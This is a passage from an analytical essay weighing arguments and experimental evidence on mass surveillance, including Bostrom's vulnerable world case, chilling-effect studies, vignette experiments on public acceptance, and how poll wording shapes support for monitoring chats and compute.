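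The second premise depends on what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Threats of punishment do not deter them. Keeping the method secret fails because someone else will rediscover it, and controlling the materials fails if they are already widely available.

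Persuading half of these people to change their minds would reduce the risk only slightly. Suppose there are 8,000 of them, and the number needed to devastate civilisation could be anywhere from one to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Cutting the group to 4,000 prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between 4,000 and 8,000. On a logarithmic scale, that doubling covers about 0.3 of one of the five tenfold ranges, so the chance is 0.3 ÷ 5, or about 6%. Bostrom estimates a 5% or 10% reduction in risk.

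The remaining option is to intercept attackers before they act. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. It would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread within days, so he considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused.

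Bostrom does not conclude that governments should do this. He calls the argument one reason among others, says its strength depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, and acknowledges that he has left out most of the downsides. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The argument also applies only to acts that nearly everyone condemns. It could not justify reading chats to find romance scams, however much people dislike them.

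### How each premise can fail

A simple calculation can compare the harm monitoring prevents with the harm it might cause. If a catastrophe counts as 100 units of harm and a lasting tyranny as 50, the benefit of monitoring is the chance of catastrophe, times the share of that risk the monitoring removes, times 100. The harm is the added chance of tyranny, times 50. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out everyday harms such as false accusations.

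| Case | Chance of catastrophe | Share of risk removed | Added chance of tyranny | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 50% | 1% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Catastrophe less likely | 0.2% | 50% | 1% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Attackers escape monitoring | 2% | 10% | 1% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Tyranny more likely | 2% | 50% | 4% | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Monitoring is worthwhile in the starting case, but changing any one of the three percentages reverses the result.

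Nobody knows the chance of catastrophe even to within a factor of ten. Bostrom considers it an open question whether his vulnerable world hypothesis is true. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which technologies that could cause catastrophe are extremely unlikely to appear. He sees disagreement over which hypothesis is true as basic to many debates about catastrophic risk. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls blindly from an urn. Inventions build on earlier inventions, he argues, so researchers could map where the dangerous ones are likely to be and avoid them.

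The most discussed danger of AI is help with biological weapons. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a 2026 forum post, collects the public evidence. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert tested on a set of virology questions, but in a laboratory trial AI assistance did not significantly raise people's overall success on the core tasks. The post treats neither result as decisive, and newer models have since appeared. In *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, a February 2026 interview with Gulan Media, Bostrom said that AI and biotechnology were "still at least a little bit off" from being able to destroy civilisation.

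A danger can be uncertain and still be serious. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing the weights of models able to help amateurs significantly with bioweapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly because of a small chance of a huge catastrophe. A one in 10,000 chance each year of a billion deaths would produce the same figure. A government couldn't tell from the record of past attacks whether the true chance was one in 10,000 or one in a million. A cheap, narrow precaution may be sensible in either case, but making everyone wear a camera would need a much firmer estimate to justify it.

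The second premise faces two objections. The first is that other defences may work. In the discussion of his essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok argued that good vaccines or protective equipment could stop an engineered pandemic without mass surveillance. A commenter replied that Bostrom was describing a technology that devastates civilisation by default, so his argument already assumes that such defences fail. This reply keeps the argument valid but makes it less useful, because a government would have to know that no vaccine could work before it could apply the conclusion. The forum post on AI misuse recommends monitoring the physical steps, such as orders for synthetic DNA, for as long as an attacker cannot avoid them. That would mean monitoring a few suppliers and their customers instead of a billion chatbot users.

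The other objection is that the monitoring would miss the people it was meant to catch. OpenAI can read what people type to ChatGPT, but no company sees what someone types to an open-weight model on their own computer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares published weights to encryption software, which anyone can copy, and argues that closing access on its own would push the danger into less visible places. *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

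Conversation logging protects people best when the most dangerous abilities exist only in models that companies run themselves. If open models acquire those abilities, logging will still catch careless attackers, but the case for reading everyone else's chats will be weaker. A government could respond by giving up some of the monitoring or by extending it to home computers. Bostrom's tags would extend it, since they would record whatever appeared on the wearer's screen. Someone who uses his argument to justify today's chat logs might therefore have to accept much broader monitoring.

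The third premise depends on how a monitoring system might be abused. Bostrom concedes that it could protect a despotic government from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone else. The labour that surveillance required used to limit such governments. The East German secret police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 people to watch a population of 16 million and still needed a vast network of informers. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance. A tyranny that could detect every conspiracy early might last much longer than earlier ones, so counting it as half as bad as a catastrophe may understate the harm.

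Surveillance could increase the danger it is meant to prevent. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule radicalises some of its victims, and he names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A fictional example is weak evidence, but Bostrom's reasoning does have a gap here, because he pays little attention to why some people want to destroy civilisation. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, criticise Bostrom's hypothesis more broadly as an uncritical use of security thinking that ends in "pervasive planetary surveillance".

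Bostrom's main reply is that refusing to build a monitoring system now may not prevent one later. He expects that the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after a few major cities had been destroyed. A system designed calmly, with several independent bodies that must all approve its use, might be safer than one designed in a panic. This is a good argument for writing the rules early but a much weaker one for building the system early, because a frightened government could switch on an existing system and discard the rules.

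### Domination without interference

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) explains why many people would object to a government collecting every chat, even if it searched them only with good reason and never abused anyone. In the republican tradition that Pettit revived, being free means having no master, not even a kind one. A slave whose owner never interferes still lives under what Pettit calls domination, because the owner could interfere at any moment and the slave could do nothing about it.

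The writer Julian Sanchez, whom Bostrom quotes, imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could switch on only with a warrant. The police might obey the law for years, but Sanchez feared that the system would be "difficult to dismantle" and too powerful a tool if the wrong people took it over. A republican would say that the residents are already less free, because they depend on the good behaviour of whoever controls the cameras.

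AI companies have a milder form of this power. Anthropic put two new privacy policies into effect between July and September 2026 without a user vote on either. Users could leave, which limits the company's power over them, but someone who needs the service for work may have to accept any later policy. A government can also gain access to data without taking over the company. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) points out that governments sometimes "launder" surveillance by buying commercially available information.

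Critics such as the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think republicans exaggerate the importance of unused power. Any large enough group could overpower any individual, so if the possibility of interference took away freedom, nobody would be free. They prefer to ask how likely interference is. Republicans can answer that some kinds of interference are much easier than others. An interior ministry that wanted to read a dissident's diary once had to send someone to break into a house, but if a company has stored the same thoughts on a server, one secret order may be enough.

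The republican objection does not rule out all monitoring. Pettit thinks power stops being dominating when the people subject to it can control its use through law, elections and effective ways to contest decisions. On that view, a company that logs chats under a statute, with outside inspectors and a right of appeal, dominates its users less than one that logs fewer chats but has full discretion over its logging. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* adds that AI could also make oversight easier, for instance by helping inspectors check far more searches than they could read themselves. But somebody outside the monitoring organisation would have to control that AI.

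### Evidence of chilling effects

People who know that someone may be watching might avoid lawful activities as well as unlawful ones, which researchers call a chilling effect. Most of the evidence dates from after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting.

Jonathon Penney (2016) counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, which he took from a list of terms that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. His data ran from January 2012 to August 2014, so he could compare the trend before and after the Snowden revelations. Traffic fell by about 20%, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no similar break.

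The weakness of this design is that other events in 2013 could also have affected readership. The Boston Marathon bombing in April may have sent unusually many people to articles on terrorism, and some decline would then have followed anyway. Penney tried to reduce such distortions by repeating the analysis without the article on Hamas, which draws readers whenever there is fighting in Gaza. The comparison articles also help, but they cannot fully account for changing interest in terrorism. Researchers also cannot tell from visitor counts why anyone stayed away.

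Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar but smaller effect in Google searches. In an early version of their study, they tracked 282 search terms in 11 countries and asked people to rate how much trouble each might cause someone with the US government. After the revelations, searches for the riskier terms fell by a few percent. Sören Preibusch (2015) studied privacy-protecting behaviour, such as using anonymous browsing tools, and found that public interest rose only briefly and habits hardly changed. People may have avoided a few alarming search terms but done little else to protect themselves.

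Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) ran an experiment, which can separate the effect of surveillance from the effect of the news. She recruited 255 people online and reminded a randomly chosen group of them that the NSA might monitor what they did on the internet. She then showed everyone an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on the Islamic State and asked how willing they would be to comment on it, share it or like it. The reminder made people less willing to speak if they believed most others disagreed with them. The effect was strongest among those who considered the surveillance justified.

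The original experiment had a small sample for a result that depends on a combination of attitudes, and participants reported what they would do rather than what they had done. A 2019 follow-up by Stoycheff and three colleagues suggested that surveillance discourages lawful political activity as well as illegal acts. Many of the more than 1,200 American internet users in a 2017 survey by Penney also said that government monitoring would make them more careful online. Both studies also relied largely on stated intentions, and few independent teams have repeated the original experiment. Together, the studies make some chilling effect likely, but they do not establish how large it is or how long it lasts.

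None of them tested chatbots, where the effect may still be weak. In DuckDuckGo's poll, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, relative, colleague or doctor. Many may confide freely because they do not know who can read their messages. If so, a company that explained its monitoring well enough to obtain valid consent might also frighten some users into silence, including people who need help. Stoycheff's experiment suggests that even users who approve of the monitoring could react this way.

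## What makes people accept surveillance: the experiments

Stoycheff's experiment tested how a reminder of surveillance changes what people will say. Other researchers vary the description of the surveillance to see what makes people accept it. Most of their experiments concern governments looking for terrorists. The purpose of the monitoring matters a great deal in those experiments, but it hardly mattered in an experiment on chatbot conversations.

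### How a vignette experiment isolates causes

An ordinary poll can show that people who fear terrorism are more likely to support surveillance, but not that the fear causes the support, because both may come from something else, such as age or politics. In a vignette experiment, researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning each person one version of a scenario to read. The groups are then alike on average, so if the sample is large, a clear difference in their answers almost certainly comes from the difference in the text.

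Oomens, van Wegberg and colleagues (2025) used this method with 1,423 Dutch adults in *Understanding public acceptance of data collection by intelligence services in the Netherlands*. In one version, the Dutch intelligence service AIVD has signs that someone is planning a terrorist attack on a Dutch target. It gathers information on a few residents of the Netherlands, asks another organisation for their flight details and keeps everything it receives. Other versions changed the threat, the duration, the people watched, the method, the type of data or what happened to the data afterwards.

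These six features can combine in 2,304 ways. The researchers chose 120 combinations that let them estimate each feature's effect separately, and each participant rated six of them from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable), for a total of 8,538 ratings. Participants rated combinations in which the AIVD destroyed irrelevant data about a third of a point higher than those in which it kept everything.

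To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide an effect by the standard deviation, which measures how much the answers vary. The standard deviation in the Dutch study was 1.54 points, so a third of a point is about 0.21 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve and half the public supports a measure, a rise of 0.2 standard deviations brings support to about 58%, and 0.5 brings it to about 69%.

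The researchers randomise only what they put into the text. Participants already have their own trust and fears, so findings about those attitudes are only correlations, as in an ordinary poll.

### The threat

In 2019 the political scientists Conrad Ziller and Marc Helbling asked people in Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom about a surveillance law that politicians supposedly wanted. The law would create an information system that combined communications data with video surveillance and facial recognition. The description came in 18 versions, which differed in whom the law covered, how secure the data was and whether the text mentioned terrorism. German participants whose version mentioned terrorism read that their country had suffered four attacks since mid-2016, with 15 deaths. Such reminders raised support by 0.26 to 0.48 standard deviations, depending on the country.

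Ziller and Helbling expected the reminder to make people more tolerant of surveillance that covers everyone, bringing support for it closer to the higher support for targeted surveillance. They found no clear sign that the gap narrowed. The reminder seems to have raised support for both by similar amounts.

The threat was also the most influential feature in the Dutch experiment. Participants were most accepting when the AIVD was investigating a terrorist plot. Their ratings were 0.28 standard deviations lower for digital attacks on the electricity network, 0.46 lower for theft of trade secrets and 0.50 lower for disinformation. Oomens and colleagues suggest that citizens may feel less personally threatened by cyberattacks and industrial espionage, and may see action against disinformation as restricting free speech.

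The evidence on whether an attack must kill people to raise support for surveillance is mixed. Jerusalem Multidisciplinary College's *Does mass surveillance really prevent cyberterrorism* reports that in an experiment by Snider, Hefetz and colleagues, *Experimenting with Threat*, support rose only when lives were lost, and not after financial or digital damage. But Arsenault, Kreps and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber scares and prophylactic policies*, found that in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel it made no difference whether the attack killed people, or whether it was a cyberattack or a conventional one. Israelis generally favoured surveillance more, whichever attack they read about. Ziller and Helbling compared a reminder of terrorism with no reminder, so the presence of a threat may matter more than its details. The Dutch results count against that, although each Dutch participant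 saw several threats and could compare them.

### The people watched and the security of their data

Support rose by 0.21 to 0.36 standard deviations when Ziller and Helbling told people the law would affect only potential criminals. Telling them it would affect all citizens made almost no difference compared with saying nothing about its scope. Most readers had probably already assumed that such a large system would include everyone, so they learned something new only when told it would be targeted.

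Another group read that independent specialists had found the software and storage "by no means secure" against data theft. This cut support by 0.19 to 0.37 standard deviations, roughly cancelling the gain from restricting monitoring to suspects. Support fell much less when people read that specialists were still debating the system's security.

The Dutch participants also preferred narrow collection, rating the collection of data on thousands of Dutch residents 0.24 standard deviations lower than collection on a few. The method of collection mattered less, with hacking a device, the least popular method, rated only 0.11 standard deviations lower than receiving the information from a foreign intelligence service.

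More surprisingly, the type of data had no significant effect overall. The Dutch participants rated collecting contact details, which reveal who talks to whom, about the same as collecting the conversations themselves. American courts, by contrast, protect what people say on the phone far better than the numbers they dial. The type of data did have a small effect in combination with the method of collection. Participants seem to have found some methods more fitting for certain types of data than for others, much as Nissenbaum's theory predicts.

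In *AI Eyes on the Road*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that participants in each of China, Europe and the United States preferred human operators to AI for traffic cameras. The AI was described as also looking for rule violations and identifying vehicles and pedestrians, so participants may have objected to these extra functions. Still, the result gives companies reason to doubt that people will mind automated scanning less than human monitoring.

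### Effectiveness, warrants and oversight

In 2016, the year after the Paris attacks, Trüdinger and Ziller presented 774 Germans with scenarios about a planned terrorist attack (*Considered effective*, 2022). Participants said how much they agreed with monitoring the phone calls and online activities of three groups: suspects with a warrant, suspects without a warrant, and as many citizens as possible without a warrant. Some scenarios said it was "relatively certain" that the measures would prevent the attack, and others said it was relatively uncertain.

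Certainty of success raised support more than any other feature of the scenario, including the number of likely victims. Trüdinger and Ziller report an increase of 0.31 to 0.64 standard deviations, which would be one of the largest effects in this field. But their regression table, which gives support on a scale from 0 to 10, implies an increase of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points for someone with moderate fears. The published figures are therefore probably in points too, which would put the true effect closer to 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations.

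Having a warrant raised support much more than certainty of success did, on either reading of the figures. Average support was 8.59 out of 10 for monitoring suspects with a warrant, 5.15 for monitoring suspects without one and 2.0 for monitoring as many citizens as possible. The comparison was not randomised, because everyone saw the three options together, which encourages people to rank them. That may also be why mass monitoring got so little support here, while 54% of Germans supported the law in Ziller and Helbling's study three years later. Participants in that study judged a single proposal whose description never mentioned warrants.

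For mass monitoring, promises of certain success had less effect on acceptance the more participants feared for their privacy and freedom, and had no effect among the most fearful. A company that published good evidence that its chat scanning works might mainly reassure users who were not very worried.

Perceived effectiveness also mattered in the Dutch study. Participants rated the scenarios 0.25 standard deviations higher for each extra point, on a five-point scale, of agreement that the AIVD is good at its work. Trust that the AIVD is properly supervised had no significant effect. Oomens and colleagues conclude that intelligence services should consider explaining themselves to the public instead of relying only on oversight reports and parliamentary debates.

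The result on oversight is weak support for this conclusion, though the conclusion may be sensible. The scenarios never varied the oversight, and every participant read before answering any questions that the AIVD must obey the law and that regulatory bodies oversee it. The different kinds of trust were also strongly correlated, and the analysis compared people who trusted the AIVD's competence equally. If good oversight is one reason people think the AIVD competent, that comparison hides part of oversight's effect. The Dutch interior ministry, which is responsible for the AIVD, helped pay for the study. The German figures suggest that people do care about an outside check when they are offered surveillance without one.

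### Whether people see a trade-off at all

Politicians often describe surveillance as trading some liberty for some safety. A person faces this trade-off only if they believe that a measure works and that it intrudes on privacy. Krueger, Best and Johnson (2020) used a 2007 telephone survey of 1,036 Americans that asked about each belief separately (*Assessing Dimensions of the Security-Liberty Trade-off in the United States*). The table shows how the answers combined for five counterterrorism measures.

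| Measure | Works and violates privacy | Works, no violation | Does not work, violates privacy | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading ordinary Americans' emails | 24% | 19% | 52% | 5% |
| Looking at the phone numbers they dial | 17% | 29% | 39% | 15% |
| Wiretapping their calls | 26% | 18% | 53% | 3% |
| Requiring them to carry a national ID card | 6% | 41% | 27% | 27% |
| X-raying airline passengers | 15% | 73% | 6% | 7% |

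Only the people in the first column of figures, about 18% on average, faced a trade-off, because they thought a measure both worked and did harm. Most of the others thought either that it worked and did no harm, or that it did harm and did not work. The yes-or-no questions may exaggerate this split, since someone who sees a trivial loss of privacy might answer that there is none. But people may also first decide whether they like a measure and then judge its benefits and harms to match.

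Political leaders probably shaped these judgements. President Bush's supporters were more likely than his opponents to consider the measures effective, and the gap was widest among those who knew most about surveillance policy. The estimated difference in the chance of rating the measures highly effective was 23 percentage points among the least informed and 53 among the best informed. This survey cannot prove that the leaders' messages caused the gap, but it suggests that teaching the public about AI monitoring might deepen disagreement if the main parties took opposite sides.

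The survey also found that greater fear of terrorism went together with greater support only among people who thought at least three of the five measures worked. This helps explain why a threat does not persuade everyone, since a danger gives people little reason to accept a search that they think will miss it.

### Learning about misuse

A person may accept a monitoring system for one purpose without having thought about its other uses. In *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, Karpa and Rochlitz (2024) tested how people respond when someone points out those uses. In autumn 2022, they described a state digital archive that would store data about all citizens and make dealing with the government easier. The archive could also combine this data with other sources, such as security cameras, to prosecute people who "violate law and order".

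In a phone survey of 2,462 Russians, 70.1% of those who heard only this vague description approved. Approval was 67.3% among those also told that someone who broke a playground bench could be banned from public transport, and 45.9% when the example was someone who took part in an unauthorised protest. A fourth group heard both examples, and 59.6% approved. Mentioning an ordinary offence seems to have made the political use sound less threatening.

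Russians in 2022 had good reason to be wary of discussing protests with a stranger on the phone. The Russian percentages include people who gave no answer, so some of the drop in approval may come from people not answering rather than disapproving. But Karpa and Rochlitz also surveyed 1,000 people online in each of four other countries, and the protest example significantly reduced approval in Estonia, Germany and Turkey. In the United States, where baseline approval was only 45.9%, the fall was smaller and not statistically significant. Americans aged 60 and over were more favourable when the system could punish protesters.

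Many people seem to have read "law and order" in the first version as a reference to crimes they wanted the state to punish. AI companies use similarly broad phrases, such as Anthropic's "comply with the law", and people may read those just as favourably.

### The different answers of ChatGPT users

The experiment by Tran and colleagues is the closest of these studies to AI monitoring. Its 300 American ChatGPT users responded to protections but not to who received the chats or why. Across 9,000 ratings, even the protections had small effects. On a scale from 0 to 100, sharing someone's conversations without informing them lowered the rating by 4.2 points compared with asking for consent in advance. Leaving in identifying details lowered it by 2.0 points, and failing to anonymise the chats lowered it by 1.4.

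In the study by Tran and colleagues, users who were only told that their data had been collected gave almost the same ratings as users who had been asked beforehand. The difference was 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. The researchers stress the importance of consent, but participants apparently minded secrecy more than not being asked.

The table below puts the main randomised effects on the same scale. The figures for Oomens and Tran are their published estimates divided by the standard deviation of all ratings.

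| Change in the description | Study | Effect on acceptance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism instead of disinformation | Oomens and colleagues | +0.50 |
| A reminder of terrorist attacks | Ziller and Helbling | +0.26 to +0.48 |
| Only potential criminals affected | Ziller and Helbling | +0.21 to +0.36 |
| A few Dutch residents instead of thousands | Oomens and colleagues | +0.24 |
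| Irrelevant data destroyed | Oomens and colleagues | +0.21 |
| Storage known to be insecure | Ziller and Helbling | −0.19 to −0.37 |
| Users not informed, instead of asked for consent | Tran and colleagues | −0.13 |
| Identifying details left in | Tran and colleagues | −0.06 |
| Chats not anonymised | Tran and colleagues | −0.04 |

The American and Dutch results on purpose differ by more than chance can explain. If "fighting terrorism" had helped as much in the American study as a terrorist threat did in the Dutch one, it would have raised ratings by about 16 points. Instead it lowered them by 1.4 points (margin of error about ±2.2) compared with "improving user experience with AI".

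The analysis may contain an error. In the published table, the figures for sharing data with China and the EU repeat those for two of the recipients, which looks like a copying mistake. *PrivacySIM* (2026), a test of whether language models can imitate people's privacy choices, reuses the data and describes the ratings as varying sharply with recipient and purpose, which contradicts the original table. The raw data are public, so other researchers can check which account is right.

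If the original table is right, the most likely explanation is that the two studies described the purpose very differently. The Dutch participants read that someone was planning an attack on a Dutch target. The Americans read only that the purpose was "fighting terrorism", with no mention of a plot or suspect. Someone who had used ChatGPT for everyday things like recipes could reasonably doubt that sharing those chats would help prevent an attack.

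The studies also differed in whose privacy was at stake. The American scenarios concerned "your ChatGPT conversations", while Oomens and colleagues deliberately wrote about other people, who might be suspects, victims or their contacts. Consistent with this, Dutch participants who worried about other people's privacy were less accepting of surveillance, but worrying about their own made no significant difference, perhaps because they did not imagine the AIVD watching them.

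Some of the American scenarios were also odd because recipients and purposes were paired at random. A charitable foundation could want health chats for personalised advertising, or a hospital could be fighting terrorism. A government agency fighting terrorism would appear in only about one scenario in 56, since there were seven recipients and eight purposes. The analysis estimated the effect of each feature separately, so it could have missed a strong reaction to a particular pairing. Under Nissenbaum's theory, people should care about such pairings.

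Fatigue may have contributed to the difference. Each American respondent answered two questions about each of 30 scenarios, and the median time for the whole survey was 17 and a half minutes. The consent, anonymity and identifying details always came in the last three sentences, where a tired reader might look first. But fatigue cannot fully explain the difference, because the threat came first in the Dutch scenarios and had the largest effect.

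Baseline acceptance also differed widely. Even with consent sought and both protections in place, the typical American scenario scored about 41 out of 100, below the neutral 50. In the Dutch study, a scenario with the least popular version of every feature would still score about 4.4 out of 7, above neutral, based on adding up the effects of each feature. The Dutch sample overrepresented older people, who were more accepting, and trust in institutions is relatively high in the Netherlands. The gap probably also reflects the difference between a known intelligence service collecting data under a law and a chatbot company passing private conversations to someone else.

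### What may not carry over to AI safety

The Dutch ranking of threats suggests that the public will support AI monitoring more for some aims than for others. Preventing a deadly attack resembles stopping the terrorist plot, while stopping a rival from copying a model is closer to preventing the theft of trade secrets. Companies that want public support therefore have a reason to talk about preventing attacks even when they also want to prevent copying. Applying these results to AI takes some guesswork, because most of the experiments were about monitoring by governments, and private companies do most chat monitoring.

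The biggest gap is the lack of past attacks. Ziller and Helbling could cite real attacks and deaths in each country. Supporters of conversation logging can now point to Tumbler Ridge, but supporters of compute monitoring have no disaster that a report on a training run would have prevented, so they have to rely on forecasts. The experiments do not show how people respond to a forecast that experts dispute. Oomens and colleagues say they did not test the perceived likelihood or certainty of a threat.

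Trüdinger and Ziller told their participants whether the monitoring in each scenario was likely to work. A ChatGPT user does not know how many attacks the scanning of chats has prevented, and OpenAI may not know either, because it cannot tell what someone it reported to the police would otherwise have done. Real monitoring of rare threats will usually be closer to the scenarios described as "relatively uncertain", which people supported less.

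Participants also face no real consequences in hypothetical scenarios. Oomens and colleagues told participants that the situations were invented, and nobody had to fear a police visit because of their answers. A real user may react more strongly to a false accusation, or may tolerate a practice they dislike because the chatbot is useful. Many of the ChatGPT users who rated data sharing as inappropriate had told the chatbot about their health.

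Finally, the participants answered within minutes of reading a few sentences, so their answers are weak evidence of how long their views would last. Reading a warning that storage is insecure differs from finding one's own medical questions on a public website. Ziller and Helbling found that their descriptions hardly changed people's trust in government, but years of reports about misuse could have a larger effect than a single paragraph. Karpa and Rochlitz come nearest to testing durability, because they show how quickly approval can fall when people hear about another use of the same system, but their archive did not yet exist, and people could still reject it before the state had any of their data. To find out whether acceptance lasts, researchers would need to question the same people before and after a real leak or a change of government.

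## How wording changes the answers in polls

Questioning the same people repeatedly is slow and expensive, so governments and campaigners mostly cite ordinary polls, which ask everyone the same question and so cannot show how much the wording mattered. In June 2013, just after Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records, one poll found the public in favour by 15 points and another found it opposed by 20, according to iMediaEthics' *Why 3 Polls on NSA Snooping Produce Wildly Contradictory Results*. The next month Pew Research Center, which had conducted the more favourable poll with the *Washington Post*, tested how much of such differences wording could explain.

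### Pew's experiment on government surveillance

Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013) describes a phone survey of 2,002 American adults. Interviewers asked whether people would favour or oppose the government collecting information from nearly all phone calls or emails in the country. Four parts of the question varied at random. The table gives slightly shortened wording from Pew's *July 11-14 and 18-21, 2013 Omnibus surveys* (2013).

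| Part of the question | Half the sample heard | The other half heard | Effect of the first version on support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information collected | Data such as the date, time and phone numbers | Recordings of calls or the text of emails | Higher |
| Medium | Phone calls | Emails | Almost none |
| Courts | "With court approval" | Nothing | +12 points |
| Purpose | "As part of anti-terrorism efforts" | Nothing | +9 points |

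With about 1,000 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than four points. The result on courts is particularly useful because the Dutch and German researchers did not randomly vary oversight. Americans also cared whether the government collected the content of their calls, which mattered little to the Dutch.

Support was 41% with the most favourable wording, in which the interviewer described the government as collecting only data about calls or emails, with court approval, to fight terrorism. It was 16% when the interviewer described the government as collecting content and mentioned neither courts nor terrorism. More people opposed the programme than favoured it, whatever the wording.

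An accurate phrase can still mislead. A court had approved the NSA's collection of phone records, but its orders covered millions of people at once. A poll respondent who heard "with court approval" and imagined a judge weighing the evidence against one suspect was approving of much narrower surveillance.

In a separate survey that July, 50% of Americans approved of the government collecting phone and internet data to fight terrorism, and 44% disapproved. Pew attributed the higher support partly to tense, because this question was about something the government was already doing rather than something it might do. But Pew had not randomly assigned the tense, and the question also left out the words "nearly all", which may have made the programme sound smaller.

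If Pew was right that people support monitoring more when a question describes it as already happening, a government could gain support by starting to monitor people before asking them about it. The same effect could make it misleading to compare polls on chat logging with polls on compute monitoring, since companies already log chats, while most compute monitoring is still a proposal.

### Three questions about one iPhone

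In February 2016 Apple was resisting a court order to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. Three pollsters asked Americans about it within a week. Two found more people against Apple than with it, and one found the reverse. The table draws on Pew Research Center's *February 18-21, 2016 Omnibus Final Topline* (2016), Ipsos' *Apple and the FBI Topline* (2016) and two Rasmussen Reports pages, *Questions* (2016) for the wording and *Is Apple Right To Challenge The FBI?* (2016) for the results.

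| Pollster | Key words | With Apple | Against Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | "terrorist attacks"; "an important part of their ongoing investigation"; "could compromise the security of other users' information" | 38% | 51% |
| Ipsos | "one of the shooters"; "forced to help the government in future cases"; "opening the door for hackers" | 46% | 35% |
| Rasmussen Reports | "one of the terrorists who committed the massacre"; "the privacy of all its customers is potentially at stake" | 36% | 50% |

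iMediaEthics' *Dueling Polls by Pew and Reuters/Ipsos* blames the wording for the contradiction between the first two polls. Pew gave one short argument for each side, but only after a question that mentioned terrorist attacks. Ipsos explained Apple's fears at length and gave no argument for the FBI.

Rasmussen also gave only Apple's argument, yet half its respondents disagreed with Apple. Words such as "terrorists" and "massacre" may have outweighed the argument. But Rasmussen phoned likely voters, while Ipsos questioned adults online a few days later. Respondents were not randomly assigned to the different wordings, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from the wording. *A New Poll Shows the Apple-Government Fight Has Split America* (Chew, 2016) reported a closer split in a poll by NBC and the *Wall Street Journal* the next month, with 42% saying Apple should cooperate and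 47% saying it should not.

Pollsters also have to simplify. Pew asked whether Apple should "unlock" the phone, but WGBH (2016) pointed out that the court had made a narrower request, that Apple help the FBI get around a function that would erase the data after ten wrong passwords. A Pew researcher defended the wording. Simplifying is harder in a poll on compute monitoring, because few people know what compute is.

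The Ipsos survey also suggests that people answer differently when the privacy at stake is their own. In the survey, 46% agreed that the government should be able to look at data on "Americans' phones" to protect against terror threats, but only 25% would give up the privacy of their own text messages to help foil foreign terrorist plots. The first question used an agreement scale and the second a yes-or-no choice, but that difference is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

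### Polls on compute and AI safety rules

The most direct poll on compute monitoring is a January 2025 YouGov survey of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 76% supported "monitoring large compute clusters", one of the measures the group was campaigning for.

The results page does not give the question, so readers cannot tell whether respondents knew who would do the monitoring, what information they would collect or what the drawbacks would be. The finding is still plausible, because monitoring a few huge data centres would have little effect on most Britons' privacy. It is much weaker evidence of support for inspecting what customers run, or for a monitoring threshold low enough to include university groups.

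The AI Policy Institute, an American research organisation, published the full wording of its June 2026 survey in *AI Toplines* (2026). It designed the questions itself and put them to 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels. None of the questions were about compute monitoring, chat logging or identity checks, but some were about related policies.

| Proposal | Objection that respondents read | Support |
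|---|---|---|
| Government safety testing of AI models | "too much influence over private technology companies"; slower American AI development | 59% |
| Export controls on AI software and hardware | Less competitive US companies; other countries building their own industries | 64% |
| A formal safety review before release | "red tape"; slower innovation; too much government control | 65% |
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems | None | 86% |

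The institute included objections to most policies, which many poll sponsors leave out. But those objections described drawbacks for companies, innovation or the country, and never mentioned that a policy might reduce respondents' own privacy or make an AI subscription more expensive. This omission matters little for model testing, which need not involve any user's data, but much more for export controls, because companies have to investigate their customers to enforce them.

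The 86% figure for the off switch is the easiest to misuse. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) explains that such controls might include licences for specialised hardware and chips that can prove facts about themselves, but respondents read none of this explanation. A campaigner therefore could not honestly cite the figure as support for tracking chips or letting a government disable them.

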